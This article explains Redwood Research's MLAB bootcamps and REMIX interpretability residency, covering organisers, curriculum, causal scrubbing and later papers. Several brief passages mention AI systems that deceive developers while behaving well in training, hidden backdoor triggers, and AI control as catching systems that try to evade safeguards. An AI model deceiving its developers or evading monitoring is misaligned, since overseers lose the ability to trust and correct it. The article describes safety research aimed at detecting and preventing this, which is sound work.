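# Redwood Research's MLAB bootcamps and REMIX residency: who ran them and what followed

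## Redwood Research and the people behind the programmes

Redwood Research is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on AI safety. In January and August 2022 it ran the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), a free course of about three weeks that taught participants to build and train neural networks. Over the following winter it ran the Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX), which paid participants to research the inner workings of language models for about a month. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief technology officer when the bootcamps began, was the central figure in all three programmes.

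### The ideas behind the programmes

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. This is hard partly because of how developers make these systems. A neural network is a program built from layers of simple arithmetic, with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers, rather than a person writing rules by hand. It feeds the network examples, measures how far the output is from the wanted output, and adjusts each number slightly to shrink the error, repeating this many thousands of times. The resulting program does well on the examples, but developers get no description of how it works and no guarantee about what it will do in new situations. Making programs this way is called machine learning, and MLAB taught it at the level of competence people need to run alignment experiments on real systems.

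GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and most language models since are transformers, a kind of neural network. A model like GPT-2 processes text as a sequence of words and word fragments. At each position, components called attention heads pull in information from earlier positions. After several layers of this, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find the internal computations that produce a given behaviour. Nadeau, Xander123 (a forum username) and colleagues (2022) gave an example from Redwood's own research in *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)*. Given a sentence in which Bob and Alice go to a store and Alice gives an apple to someone, the small version of GPT-2 predicts that the recipient is Bob. Redwood's researchers worked out which attention heads produce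 that prediction and what each contributes. Such work is relevant to alignment because a system might behave well throughout training because it is misleading its developers. Behavioural tests could not distinguish it from a system that behaves equally well for the right reasons, but inspecting their internals might.

Redwood looked for most of its students among effective altruists, who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Longtermists within the movement give great weight to future generations, and so to preventing catastrophes that would end civilisation or permanently damage it. Many of them count advanced AI among the most likely causes. When Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure advertised the first bootcamp in autumn 2021, they expected to invite about 20 "technically talented effective altruists". For the second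 round, in 2022, Redwood let anyone apply but warned that selection would strongly favour people who wanted to work on alignment or on other parts of effective altruism. REMIX had looser criteria, and Nadeau and colleagues told applicants with no interest in the movement that they were eligible.

### Redwood in 2021

Redwood was only a few months old when it planned the first bootcamp. *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, which Redwood published in January 2026, gives the fullest account of those months. The speakers are Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, who first came to Redwood to write and teach MLAB material and is now its chief scientist. Shlegeris recalls that he and some others dropped a different project in mid-2021 and turned to experimental safety research with "maybe six" people.

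That number matches the full-time technical team Redwood Research listed in September 2021: Shlegeris, Nate Thomas, Daniel Ziegler, Seraphina Nix, Ben Weinstein-Raun and Adam Scherlis. By October it had ten staff in total. Answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum that month, Redwood Research named its leaders as Thomas (chief executive), Shlegeris (chief technology officer) and Bill Zito (chief operating officer). Thomas also sat on the board with Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center, and Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

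Open Philanthropy was also Redwood's main funder. The EA Forum wiki entry *Redwood Research* reports that it had granted Redwood over $9.4 million by July 2022, with nearly $1.3 million more coming from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. These totals are for the whole organisation, with no separate cost given for the bootcamps.

The first research project began in August 2021, at Christiano's suggestion. Redwood took a language model that continued snippets of fan fiction and tried to stop it from ever describing anyone getting injured. The method was adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that make a system fail and then training it on those failures. A second network, the classifier, read each snippet with its proposed continuation and estimated the chance that a human reader would see an injury in it. The program kept generating continuations until one scored below a set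 limit. Contractors labelled the classifier's training examples. Redwood also wanted the filter to preserve the quality of the writing, so that human judges would prefer the filtered continuation about half the time. Once the classifier was good enough, Redwood planned to train a single model that would behave as well without the filter.

Redwood used fan fiction to practise driving a failure rate towards zero, because a future system might have some behaviour, such as deceiving its developers, that they could never tolerate even once. In late September it was still some way from that goal. The classifier was still passing a continuation in which a narrator fires a gun at a man and then says only that the shot had the expected effect.

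Shlegeris now thinks the project went "kind of surprisingly badly". Redwood thought at the time that it had gone well, which he now says was perhaps premature. Late in 2021 it split its research between more adversarial training and a new interpretability effort. It decided to run the bootcamp at around the same time, when it had worked on only one machine learning project and had not finished it.

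The argument for teaching so early was that there were very few people to hire. In the October question session, a Redwood staff member estimated that roughly 100 people worldwide were doing alignment research because of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster), and guessed that another 30 to 100 would start if the right institutions existed. These were loose estimates, rounded to something like the nearest power of ten, but a course for 20 people was still large relative to a field of that size. Redwood also listed hiring good researchers among its biggest bottlenecks, and Shlegeris remembers competing for recruits with Anthropic, the AI company founded earlier that year. An old Redwood jobs page explicitly links teaching with hiring. Its list of filled posts includes a "Recruiting and MLAB Lead", whose duties combined recruitment strategy with programmes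 for finding and developing candidates. The page doesn't name the person who held the post.

Both bootcamps took place at Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley that Redwood Research created and ran for longtermist organisations. People from the Alignment Research Center, Open Philanthropy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups in the field, often worked there, and participants ate lunch with them and went to the same events. For a student from elsewhere, this was possibly as valuable as the classes, since a good share of the people who hired and funded alignment researchers in 2021 spent time at Constellation.

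Redwood and Constellation have since separated, and Constellation is now an independent nonprofit that runs its own research centre and supports fellowships in AI safety. Redwood's research has also changed. Its home page in November 2026, *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*, puts "AI control" first, meaning the design of monitoring and other safeguards that should hold even if an AI system is trying to get round them.

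### Who did what

Shlegeris designed the first curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the coding school App Academy. Shlegeris has a computer science degree from the Australian National University and worked at MIRI before Redwood. He later took over as chief executive, and a May 2024 copy of Redwood Research's *Buck Shlegeris* page lists him under that title. In the podcast he still talks about recruiting for the organisation.

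Ruggeri brought the teaching experience. Posting as ruggeri on the programmers' forum Hacker News, he says he wrote App Academy's original curriculum, taught the course and trained several hundred students who became software engineers. He writes about the school in the past tense and mentions no current job.

Lightcone Infrastructure co-organised only the January round. It is a Berkeley organisation, led by Oliver Habryka, that runs the discussion forum LessWrong. The joint announcement credits Lightcone without naming any of its staff, so it doesn't show how much of the work Habryka did himself.

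By the second round, Redwood was organising alone, and Max Nadeau was answering applicants' questions from a Redwood email address. That autumn his name came first on the REMIX announcement. Nadeau, a Harvard computer science graduate, moved into grantmaking in October 2023. According to Coefficient Giving's *Max Nadeau*, he is an associate program officer for technical AI safety there. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, paid for much of Redwood's early work.

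Xander123, the second name on the REMIX announcement, is probably Xander Davies, who studied computer science at Harvard, as Nadeau did, and founded the Harvard AI Safety Team, a student group. The evidence is circumstantial, because the byline has only the username and the match is based only on the first name and the Harvard connection. MATS's *Xander Davies*, a profile from a training programme for alignment researchers, lists him as leader of the red team at the UK AI Security Institute, the group that attacks AI companies' safeguards to find their weaknesses. He joined the institute's founding team and began a doctorate at Oxford in 2024, according to OATML's *Xander Davies*, his research group's page.

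Shlegeris and Thomas were the other two names on the announcement. Thomas co-founded Redwood and was its chief executive for two years. In September 2025, Redwood Research's page *Nate Thomas* listed him as chair of Redwood's board and chief executive of Constellation. By March 2026, his entry in The Org, a commercial staff directory, described him as Constellation's founder, adviser and former chief executive. Constellation's team page in December 2026 listed Nicole Ross as interim chief executive and did not list Thomas.

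Chris MacLeod developed curriculum for both MLAB and REMIX, though his name appears in none of the announcements. He had earlier designed assessments at Triplebyte, whose programming tests Redwood used to screen REMIX applicants. The evidence for his role is a profile at the safety organisation FAR.AI, *Chris MacLeod*. It is marked as updated in April 2026 but describes his work on the two programmes in the present tense, so that wording must be older than the date and is not a reliable source for what he does now.

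### The App Academy model and Shlegeris's motives

Shlegeris took the format from his own education. At 19 he travelled to the United States to attend App Academy, which taught web development full time. He says in the podcast that most of the other students were much older and had already had one disappointing career. He remembers a wedding photographer from Minnesota who earned very little and saw the course as his one chance at something better. The students lived together on the floor of the office and programmed for most of the day. Shlegeris contrasts this with college, where he felt the social pressure was towards "screwing around".

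He also gives a more practical reason. Beginners in programming lose hours to small obstacles that someone nearby who knows the answer can clear quickly. With enough such help, a student can stay absorbed in the work for most of the day, and he wanted to reproduce that for machine learning. In the 2022 announcement, he also argued that participants would learn faster by building many small things than by reading papers or trying to replicate whole ones, because they would find out sooner whether they had understood.

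MLAB could copy only part of this. App Academy's students owed tuition only once they had found work as software engineers, so the school had a direct stake in their getting jobs, and many students badly needed the money. Redwood charged nothing and paid for travel, housing and food, and about two thirds of the first group were students who could not yet take a full-time job. MLAB kept the long days and the helpers but lacked the desperation that Shlegeris credits for much of App Academy's energy. Its participants had to be motivated by interest in the subject or concern about AI.

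Shlegeris describes three hopes for the bootcamp, in "kind of equal parts": some participants would do good safety research at Redwood, some would do it elsewhere, and others would do something useful that was not safety research. His example of the third is Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation organisation METR. He does not regard most of METR's work as safety research in the direct sense, but he thinks it is good that she knows more machine learning.

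Greenblatt then asked him how much of the aim had been to improve people who were already heading into safety work, and how much to win over people who were not. Shlegeris put about 70% on the first, which meant giving people who were already fairly interested a better chance of getting safety jobs and making them better at those jobs. The organisers also admitted some people with little chance of switching, including a young quantitative trader who told them on arrival that he was very unlikely to give up his salary for safety work.

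These memories date from more than three years later and are shaky on detail. Shlegeris recalls about 40 participants at the first bootcamp, which he dates to December 2021. According to Redwood's announcement of the second round, the first had 28 participants and took place in January 2022. The 70% is best read as "mostly". The general picture fits what Redwood published at the time. Redwood said it preferred applicants who wanted to work on alignment, as one would expect of a course aimed mainly at people already interested. In the same announcement, Shlegeris also recommended MLAB to people who did not plan a long-term career in technical alignment research, as long as knowing machine learning would help them in whatever they did instead.

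## How the two bootcamps were taught and who attended

### Applying for a place

The organisers had little time to fill the first bootcamp. *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* (Habryka and Buck, 2021) announced it on 3 November for a start on 3 January, and gave applicants 12 days. (Buck is the name Shlegeris uses on the forum.) The organisers allowed more time for the second. *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* (Buck and Nadeau, 2022) invited applications from 6 May to 27 May for a course due to begin on 15 August.

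Applicants filled in a form, took online tests and then talked to one of the organisers. Redwood Research wanted people who were already strong programmers and knew about a year's worth of university applied mathematics. They had to know basic vector calculus and what the eigenvectors of a matrix are (the directions that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning). During the course, fast learners could pick up the Jacobian matrix, which sets out how each output of a function responds to each of its inputs, and a notation that draws multiplications between large arrays of numbers as shapes joined by lines.

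Redwood did not ask for machine learning experience. When a forum reader asked whether a beginner could study the material for a month and then work as a teaching assistant, Nadeau said this was possible but unlikely, and that such a person would fit better as a participant.

The first round had many more applicants than places, and Redwood encouraged those it turned down to apply again. It did not say how many people applied, so the acceptance rate is unknown. Redwood also worded its preference for effective altruists differently for different audiences. On the Alignment Forum, a site for technical researchers, it left out the movement's name and asked instead for "leveraged-seeming plans to improve the future". That wording probably describes much the same people, but it would have put off fewer readers from outside the movement.

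Everyone accepted to the first round got the use of a desktop computer with the machine learning software already installed, which is often difficult to do. Because university terms start at different times in January, Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure let people start on the first day and stay as long as they could. Some of the first group may therefore have missed the later weeks.

### What participants built

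Participants did exercises in array programming before they arrived. This means writing one instruction that applies to a whole grid of numbers, instead of a loop that handles them one by one. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most neural networks, do thousands of small calculations at once, so code written this way runs far faster on them. The exercises used PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library.

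Participants began week 1 by using array operations to write a renderer, a program that works out what a three-dimensional scene looks like from a given point. This project involved no machine learning. Then they built ResNet, a well-known network for recognising what is in a photograph. They wrote every layer themselves and loaded in the numbers from a copy that someone else had already trained. They could test their work immediately, because the program would label photographs as well as the original did if they had connected the layers correctly, and would usually produce nonsense if they had made a mistake.

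They then applied interpretability techniques to the same network and wrote the procedures that adjust a network's numbers during training. They ran searches over hyperparameters, the settings a person chooses before training, such as the size of each adjustment. They built a small imitation of PyTorch. An optional extra day covered CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs directly, and participants could see how close their own code came to PyTorch's speed.

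Week 2 was about transformers. Participants built GPT-2 and BERT from scratch. BERT is an earlier Google model that learns by filling in missing words, and people mostly use it to classify text. Participants again loaded the real BERT's weights into their own version. For GPT-2 they wrote beam search, a way of generating text that keeps several promising continuations at each step instead of only the likeliest word. They then fine-tuned both models, training them a little further on narrower data. BERT learned to sort texts into categories, the same type of task as Redwood's injury classifier, and GPT-2 learned to imitate a particular body of writing. The week also included interpretability work on GPT-2.

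Large models need many GPUs, and participants learned three ways to divide the work among them. In data-parallel training, taught at the end of week 2, every GPU holds a full copy of the model, processes its own batch of examples, and pools the resulting adjustments with those from the other GPUs. This fails once a model is too big for one GPU's memory. Week 3 therefore covered pipeline parallelism, which puts different layers on different GPUs, and tensor parallelism, which splits the arithmetic inside a single layer.

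The rest of week 3 was mostly reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for its actions rather than from correct answers. Participants implemented two standard methods, deep Q-networks and policy gradients. A deep Q-network estimates how much future reward each available action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. Policy gradient methods instead adjust the network directly, making actions that led to high reward more likely. Participants then applied reinforcement learning to language models, where each action is the choice of the next word. Companies use the same approach to train chatbots on human ratings, so this was probably the part of the course closest to how developers try to align commercial systems.

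An optional fourth week left time for final projects and question sessions with alignment researchers.

Redwood described this schedule after the fact, and it differs from the one it had advertised. The November plan did not include reinforcement learning and set aside the third week for training transformers on various tasks and diagnosing the results. The organisers had warned that the curriculum was still changing. For August, they expected to teach transformer interpretability more systematically, because Redwood's staff had spent the months in between researching it, and they thought they might add more of the relevant mathematics.

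A shortened version of the course shows roughly how much fitted into a day. Rio P, an organiser of a two-week MLAB for about ten people in Oxford, allotted a day each to the renderer, ResNet and backpropagation, the method for working out how to adjust a network's numbers. Participants were to build GPT and generate text with it in a single day. An ordinary processor was enough for most of these exercises, and Rio P preferred a GPU only for ResNet, the hyperparameter search and generating text.

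### Backpropagation by hand

The PyTorch imitation centred on backpropagation. Training a network requires calculating how much the error would change if each of the network's numbers changed slightly. Backpropagation does this for all the numbers in one pass backwards through the calculation. Changing the numbers one at a time and rerunning the network would take a hundred million runs for each round of adjustments in a model with a hundred million numbers.

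The following sum is an illustration of the method, made up for the purpose and not taken from the course. Let f = (ab + c)², with a = 2, b = 3 and c = 1. The program first works forwards and stores each intermediate result:

- u = ab = 6
- v = u + c = 7
- f = v² = 49

Then it goes back from the end, asking at each step how fast f changes.

- The slope of v² is 2v, so f changes 14 times as fast as v.
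- Since v is just u plus c, a small change in either passes to v undiminished. The gradient for c is therefore 14, and so is the gradient for u.
- Since u is a times b, a small change in a changes u by three times as much, because b is 3. The gradient for a is 14 × 3 = 42.
- By the same reasoning, with a equal to 2, the gradient for b is 14 × 2 = 28.

One of these is easy to check. Raising a from 2 to 2.01 raises f from 49 to 7.03², or about 49.42. That rise of about 0.42 matches the gradient of 42.

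If f were the error of a network, training would now move each number slightly against its gradient. With a step of one hundredth of the gradient, a falls to 1.58, b to 2.72 and c to 0.86, and f drops from 49 to about 26.6. Repeating the two passes would shrink f further.

To turn this into software, a student has to make every operation store its inputs and its own rule for passing gradients back, and then go through the operations in reverse order. Someone who only read the formula would miss some of the traps. Suppose the last term is a instead of c, so that f = (ab + a)². Now v is 8, f changes 16 times as fast as v, and a affects f through both terms, which contribute 16 × 3 = 48 and 16 × 1 = 16 to the gradient. The right gradient is their sum, 64. A program that overwrites the first figure with the second will run without an error message and then train badly. A student who has had to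 find that bug is unlikely to forget how the method works.

### The working day

Participants spent about eight hours a day on pair programming, in which two people work on the same code. They also had daily lectures and readings. The course ran five days a week, or six with the optional day, so someone who attended all three weeks did at least 120 hours of programming. Redwood strongly advised against combining it with any other commitment, since the first group had found it time-consuming.

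The organisers set more material each day than everyone could finish, and said so in advance. They wanted the atmosphere to be "focused but not frantic", and preferred deep understanding to finishing everything. Working in pairs helps people understand the material because each person has to explain their reasoning to the other, although one partner can end up doing most of the thinking. When both partners were stuck, they could ask a TA.

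TAs were paid, and Redwood expected them either to know the material already or to have a free month beforehand to study all of it. Redwood pitched the job as a way to consolidate that knowledge and get to know Redwood and the wider alignment community around San Francisco.

The announcements don't name any TAs or lecturers. The first says only that engineers from alignment organisations would teach. Greenblatt is the best-documented TA, thanks to his podcast with Shlegeris. According to Redwood Research, his employment began in December 2021, a month before the first round. The profile *Chris MacLeod* doesn't specify which round MacLeod wrote material for, or mention any teaching.

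Another possible name is Tao Lin, a Redwood staff member who features the course's code repository on his GitHub profile. This is weak evidence, because people can feature projects they had little part in. The repository does show that the material eventually became public. In the summer of 2022, forum readers who could not spare three weeks were asking for it, and one of them reported that it was not available. Redwood Research later offered access on request and said on the same page that it had no plans for a third round.

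### Small programs and little alignment theory

The ResNet exercise shows why Shlegeris preferred small programs to papers. A participant who misunderstands one layer finds out the same afternoon, while someone who reads a paper may never find out. Someone reproducing a whole paper may learn only after days of training that the results don't match, and the fault could lie in their code, the settings, or a detail the paper left out.

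He acknowledged that the choice also reflected some slightly unusual opinions he held about machine learning research, though he said many of the specialists he had talked to mostly agreed with him. One fairly clear drawback is that exercises with known answers don't teach anyone to choose a research question or decide when to abandon one, and only the optional project week gave much practice at that. Still, this was probably the right order to learn things in for people who could not yet build a network.

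Many participants in the first round said in the closing survey that they were surprised by how much they liked implementing things, and by how little of the main curriculum was about alignment when the bootcamp had "alignment" in its name. The exception was an optional day on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when a false answer would look just as good to the people checking it.

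Shlegeris explained that alignment research on real systems takes basically the same skills as understanding those systems in general, so participants might as well study the systems first and apply what they had learned to alignment later. He made a partial exception for interpretability, which was taught throughout the course because he thought it was a good way to learn how networks work and would be useful in several kinds of research. Alignment otherwise came up in the question sessions with researchers and in a lot of casual conversation.

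The argument is reasonable as far as technique goes, but if the skills are general, they are equally useful to someone who wants to make AI systems more powerful and has no interest in safety. Shlegeris thought that the best curriculum for machine learning jobs outside Redwood would not be very different. Whether the course helped alignment therefore depended much more on whom Redwood admitted and whom the participants met at Constellation than on the syllabus.

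### The two rounds compared

The second round was the larger one, and Redwood expected it to have a smaller proportion of students.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 3–22 January 2022 | 15 August–2 September 2022, as advertised |
| Organisers | Redwood and Lightcone | Redwood |
| Places planned | About 20 | About 40 |
| Participants | 28 | No published count |
| Students | At least two thirds | About half expected |
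| Survey | "Rated highly", according to Redwood | Average of 9.2 out of 10 for likelihood to recommend |

The attendance figure of 28 for the first round is reliable. The organisers published it less than four months after the course ended, and it is a specific number, eight more than they had planned for. Shlegeris's recollection of about 40 people in December 2021 is almost certainly mistaken. Forty was the planned size of the second round, and December 2021 was when Greenblatt arrived, so Shlegeris may have attached these details to the wrong event.

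The only information on the size of the August bootcamp is Redwood's plan for 40 places. If Redwood filled them, the two bootcamps taught nearly 70 people in total. But the first exceeded its target by 40%, so the second could easily have been larger or smaller than planned.

The student share for January, about 19 of the 28 participants, is a minimum because Redwood counted only students who were not free to take a job straight away. The others were meant to include young professionals and people with established careers in alignment or effective altruism who wanted to brush up their machine learning. Several participants had worried beforehand that they knew too much or too little to benefit, but said in the survey that they were pleasantly surprised. Shlegeris had expected the course to work for experienced people too, and reported learning some useful details himself while preparing it.

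The 9.2 comes from Redwood Research's announcement of REMIX that autumn. It is participants' average answer when asked how likely they were to recommend future MLAB programmes to a friend or colleague. The score is very high and fits the first group's enthusiasm, but Redwood published it in an advertisement without saying how many people had answered. The respondents had also just spent three weeks in California at Redwood's expense, among others who shared their interests. They clearly enjoyed the course and thought it worthwhile, but Redwood published no test of how much machine learning they had learned.

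## The REMIX residency and why the programmes stopped

### Interpretability research in parallel

Redwood wanted to use REMIX to find out whether a large group of newcomers could do useful interpretability research side by side. Nadeau and colleagues announced the programme on 27 October 2022, and applications closed on 13 November after an extension. Redwood planned to take 30 to 50 people for at least a month, mostly in December and January. It offered to pay for their travel, housing and time, but gave no rate of pay in the announcement. A few participants would arrive early, stay for about two months and lead teams.

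Applicants needed basic Python and linear algebra but no interpretability experience. Redwood Research was keen on people who had done experiments in other sciences, such as biology or economics, because the work is mostly forming guesses about a network and designing tests that could prove them wrong. Experiments on networks are unusually easy to control, since a researcher can rerun one with only a single thing changed. Redwood could not promise visas to applicants from abroad, because REMIX was paid research and not purely a course.

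Redwood hoped to get more worked-out explanations of what language models do, along with some future employees. It also wanted practice at running big collaborative projects, in case alignment research ever needed a huge one. Shlegeris wrote that he personally expected the research to be worth what the programme cost, but that there were strong reasons to doubt this. He said the decision rested partly on "more boring, capacity-building considerations", such as training people.

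The first week followed MLAB's format of pair programming and prepared exercises:

- Monday: use Redwood's software to read the output of individual attention heads and to interfere with them.
- Tuesday: reproduce known results about induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in a text.
- Wednesday: test explanations of those heads with causal scrubbing, Redwood's new method for checking interpretability claims.
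- Thursday: reproduce causal scrubbing results on a small transformer that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced.
- Friday: reproduce part of the work on how GPT-2 picks Bob over Alice as the person receiving the apple.

After that, participants were to work in small groups, mostly on the small version of GPT-2, and spend part of their time reading and criticising each other's findings. Redwood's staff would direct the work by default, so participants did not need to bring a research plan. The Bob and Alice result had already shown that such research could be difficult. When Redwood's researchers removed the attention heads they thought were mainly responsible, GPT-2 did the task almost as well as before, because other heads changed their behaviour to compensate, for reasons the researchers did not know.

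Redwood did not publish attendance figures. Anonymous critics later wrote that 30 to 50 people came, but they probably copied that range from the announcement. Redwood wrote on its page about the programme that REMIX "ran for the first time" that winter, so it may have been considering a second run.

### How causal scrubbing works

Until 2022, Redwood had thought it risky to spread interpretability research across many people, because the field had no agreed standard of evidence. Someone senior had to study each explanation closely to judge whether it was good, which is impractical with dozens of beginners. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, whose eight authors include Chan, Garriga-Alonso, Shlegeris, Greenblatt and Thomas, proposed a test that a computer can run. REMIX participants could explore however they liked, but Redwood planned to require them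 to run this test on all serious results before internal review.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* uses a toy network to introduce its method for testing a hypothesis about how a network works. The toy network receives three numbers and predicts whether a statement about them is true. Suppose a researcher thinks part A of the network checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second number, and part D reports whether either check succeeded. The researcher also thinks part C and the third number are irrelevant.

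1. The researcher writes the explanation as a diagram and matches each step in it to a part of the network.
2. The program picks an input, such as (5, 6, 7), and works backwards from the network's output.
3. Wherever the explanation includes a part, the program replaces that part's activity with its activity on another input for which the explanation gives the same answer. For part A, the input (8, 0, 4) will do, because 8 is also greater than 3.
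4. Wherever the explanation leaves a part out, the program uses that part's activity on an input chosen at random.
5. The program runs the network on this mixture, records how well it does, and repeats the process many times.

If the explanation is right, these swaps remove nothing the network needs, so it should do about as well as before. But if part A really passes on the exact size of the first number, and later parts use it, replacing a 5 with an 8 will lower the score.

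A simpler and more common test sets the supposedly irrelevant parts to zero. Redwood objected that this puts the network in a state it may never have been in during training, so its performance can change for reasons unrelated to the explanation. The explanation usually claims only that a part carries no information relevant to the task, not that the network could work without it. Replacing the part's activity with its activity on a random input keeps the part behaving normally and removes only its connection to the current input.

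Researchers then turn the result into a percentage. A network's loss is a measure of its error, so lower is better. L_model is the loss of the intact network and L_scrubbed is the loss after the swaps. L_random is the loss when the network's answers are shuffled, so that each answer goes with the wrong question. The share of performance that the explanation preserves is

(L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

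In a hypothetical example with a shuffled loss of 5, a scrubbed loss of 4 and an intact loss of 3, the share is (5 − 4) / (5 − 3), or 50%. It is not a true fraction, because it can go above 100% or below zero. A scrubbed loss of 6 would give −50%.

A high score does not prove an explanation right. If someone claims that every detail of the network matters, the program has almost nothing to swap, and the score will be near 100% even though nobody has learned anything. The method can therefore only reject explanations. Researchers get the most from it by starting with a vague claim, gradually making it more specific, and checking whether the score stays high.

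### Redwood's own scores

Redwood tried causal scrubbing on induction heads in a small two-layer language model. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", an induction head helps the model predict "Potter" again. According to *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a simple explanation, close to one other researchers had published earlier in 2022, accounted for only 35% of the loss. A slightly more general version reached 89%. Redwood's researchers said that even this version was not fully specific or fully understandable to a person.

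The bracket network seemed a good candidate for a complete explanation because its task has a simple solution. A string of brackets is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones at any point, reading from the left. The string "())(" passes the first check but fails the second. Redwood Research thought it had found two attention heads that together perform the first check and confirm that the string starts with an opening bracket, and a third that performs the second check.

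Redwood's most detailed version of this explanation scored 72%, which is less impressive than it sounds. Only 26% of the test strings were balanced, so a program that always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have had a loss of 0.573. The scrubbed network's loss was 1.22, about twice as high. It still scored 72% because the score uses a very high loss for comparison, the one produced by matching the original network's confident answers to the wrong questions. Redwood's researchers acknowledged this but argued that the result was still meaningful, since making the scrubbed network less confident would probably make it much better than the constant guess. That seems plausible, but a percentage that needs so much explanation was a shaky basis for reviewing the work of dozens of newcomers.

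### Papers that credit REMIX

The clearest research result from the programme is a paper on how GPT-2 compares numbers, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). According to the paper, Michael Hanna and Ollie Liu did their work as part of REMIX, and Alexandre Variengien did his during an internship. They gave the small version of GPT-2 sentences about, for example, a war that began in 1732, cut off after the first two digits of the closing year. Then they measured how probable the model made each possible pair of final digits. In this example, a valid pair is greater than 32. Over 10,000 such sentences, the total probability of valid years exceeded that of invalid ones by 81.7 percentage points on average.

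To find out how GPT-2 does this, they changed the start year to one ending in 01 and fed the altered sentence to one component at a time, along chosen routes through the network. If a component helps rule out years before 1732, giving it 1701 should make the answers worse. They found seven attention heads that attend to the start year and pass it on. Four later components, called multi-layer perceptrons, then raise the probability of years after it.

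Hanna and colleagues tested this in two ways. When they gave the correct year only to the components and connections they had identified, and the 01 year to everything else, the margin was 72.7 points, which they report as 89.5% of the original. When they reversed the inputs, it fell to −36.6, meaning GPT-2 gave more probability to impossible years than to possible ones. The same components were also active in related tasks. They concluded that GPT-2 does more than recall memorised examples but has no general ability to do arithmetic.

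This is a careful result, and about as much as Redwood could have hoped for from people who had a month or two. They used Redwood's software, and their final check is based on a similar idea to causal scrubbing. However, the 89.5% is not a share of loss, so it cannot be compared directly with the induction score.

REMIX also contributed to an attempt to automate this sort of search. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy and colleagues (2023) wrote that their work would not have been possible without Redwood's support through REMIX. They also thanked Oliver Hayman, who worked on an earlier prototype during the programme. Redwood had given automation as one reason for wanting more examples of explained behaviour. It published no list of REMIX projects, so outsiders cannot tell what share of the groups produced anything.

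### Redwood loses confidence in interpretability

Shlegeris had doubts about this kind of research before anyone arrived. In the October announcement he called it "streetlight interpretability", after the man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because the light is better there. Redwood had picked the Bob and Alice task, and others like it, because it expected them to be easy to explain. He suspected that models mostly work through "huge piles of correlations and heuristics" with no simple explanation. He still thought the research was worth doing, though he could imagine its value falling off after another ten projects or so.

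His evidence was an attempt to explain how a model chooses between "is" and "was". Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe this work in their podcast, but they never published most of it. Greenblatt chose the question because getting "is" and "was" right makes a fairly large difference to a model's overall performance, whether or not the choice is easy to explain. He took language models with two to four layers and split their predictions into the effects of single words, then of pairs of words, and so on. He found a great many small rules, some of which corrected others. One gave slightly more weight to a word if it was capitalised. He saw no obvious way to reproduce the model's behaviour from these rules except by training another model.

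Causal scrubbing supported the same conclusion. Shlegeris says Redwood applied it to various explanations that people had given over the years and found the scores "pretty unimpressive". Greenblatt adds that published work had led Redwood to think researchers understood these models better than they did, though he allows that Redwood may not have read the papers carefully enough. He thinks people can easily mistake one real mechanism behind a behaviour for the whole explanation, because they often don't ask how much of the effect it accounts for.

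The two men date the change slightly differently. Shlegeris remembers wondering whether mechanistic interpretability made sense as he walked around the empty classroom where he had been giving talks, during a week-long break in the programme in about December 2022. Greenblatt says that they were already much more pessimistic before REMIX. The October announcement supports Greenblatt, because it contains the main objection and the "is" and "was" example. But Shlegeris describes that week as one event in a longer decline, so both memories can be right. He probably began REMIX with serious reservations and lost most of his remaining confidence halfway through. Redwood had expected most participants to come as a large group in January. If they did, they started just after the programme's main organiser had stopped believing in much of it.

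They also found it hard to connect the research to a practical use. The problems they listed that might require looking inside a model usually had an easier first step than producing a detailed explanation. In early 2023, Redwood tried to detect backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. It began with complicated methods, some based on causal scrubbing, and found that simple ones did better.

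Later that year, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy asked Shlegeris and Greenblatt what they would do if they had to align powerful AI systems immediately. Nearly all the promising measures they could clearly describe involved stopping a system from doing harm or catching it when it tried, and this became Redwood's work on AI control. Shlegeris now says Redwood should basically not have done interpretability at all, though he thinks the field may be useful for reasons other than the ones Redwood started with.

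### Criticism of the scale of REMIX

In March 2023, anonymous critics published an assessment of Redwood on the Effective Altruism Forum. Citing private conversations, they wrote that many REMIX projects had too little research mentorship and failed in ways Redwood could have foreseen. They also questioned whether the programme had been justified, given that Redwood did not intend to pursue the agenda for more than another six months. In a later comment, they estimated that as much as 25–30% of Redwood's spending had gone on scaling up projects, such as REMIX, before Redwood had a research agenda it was confident in.

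Nobody can check the spending estimate, because the critics did not show how they reached it and Redwood published no budget for REMIX. The complaint about mentorship is easier to believe. By the critics' count, Redwood had at most 15 researchers, or 20 with interns. With 30 to 50 participants, each of the 15 would have had two or three newcomers to mentor, even if all of them had dropped their own work. The critics acknowledged that expanding quickly had been easier to defend before November 2022, when the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX ended a major source of effective altruist funding.

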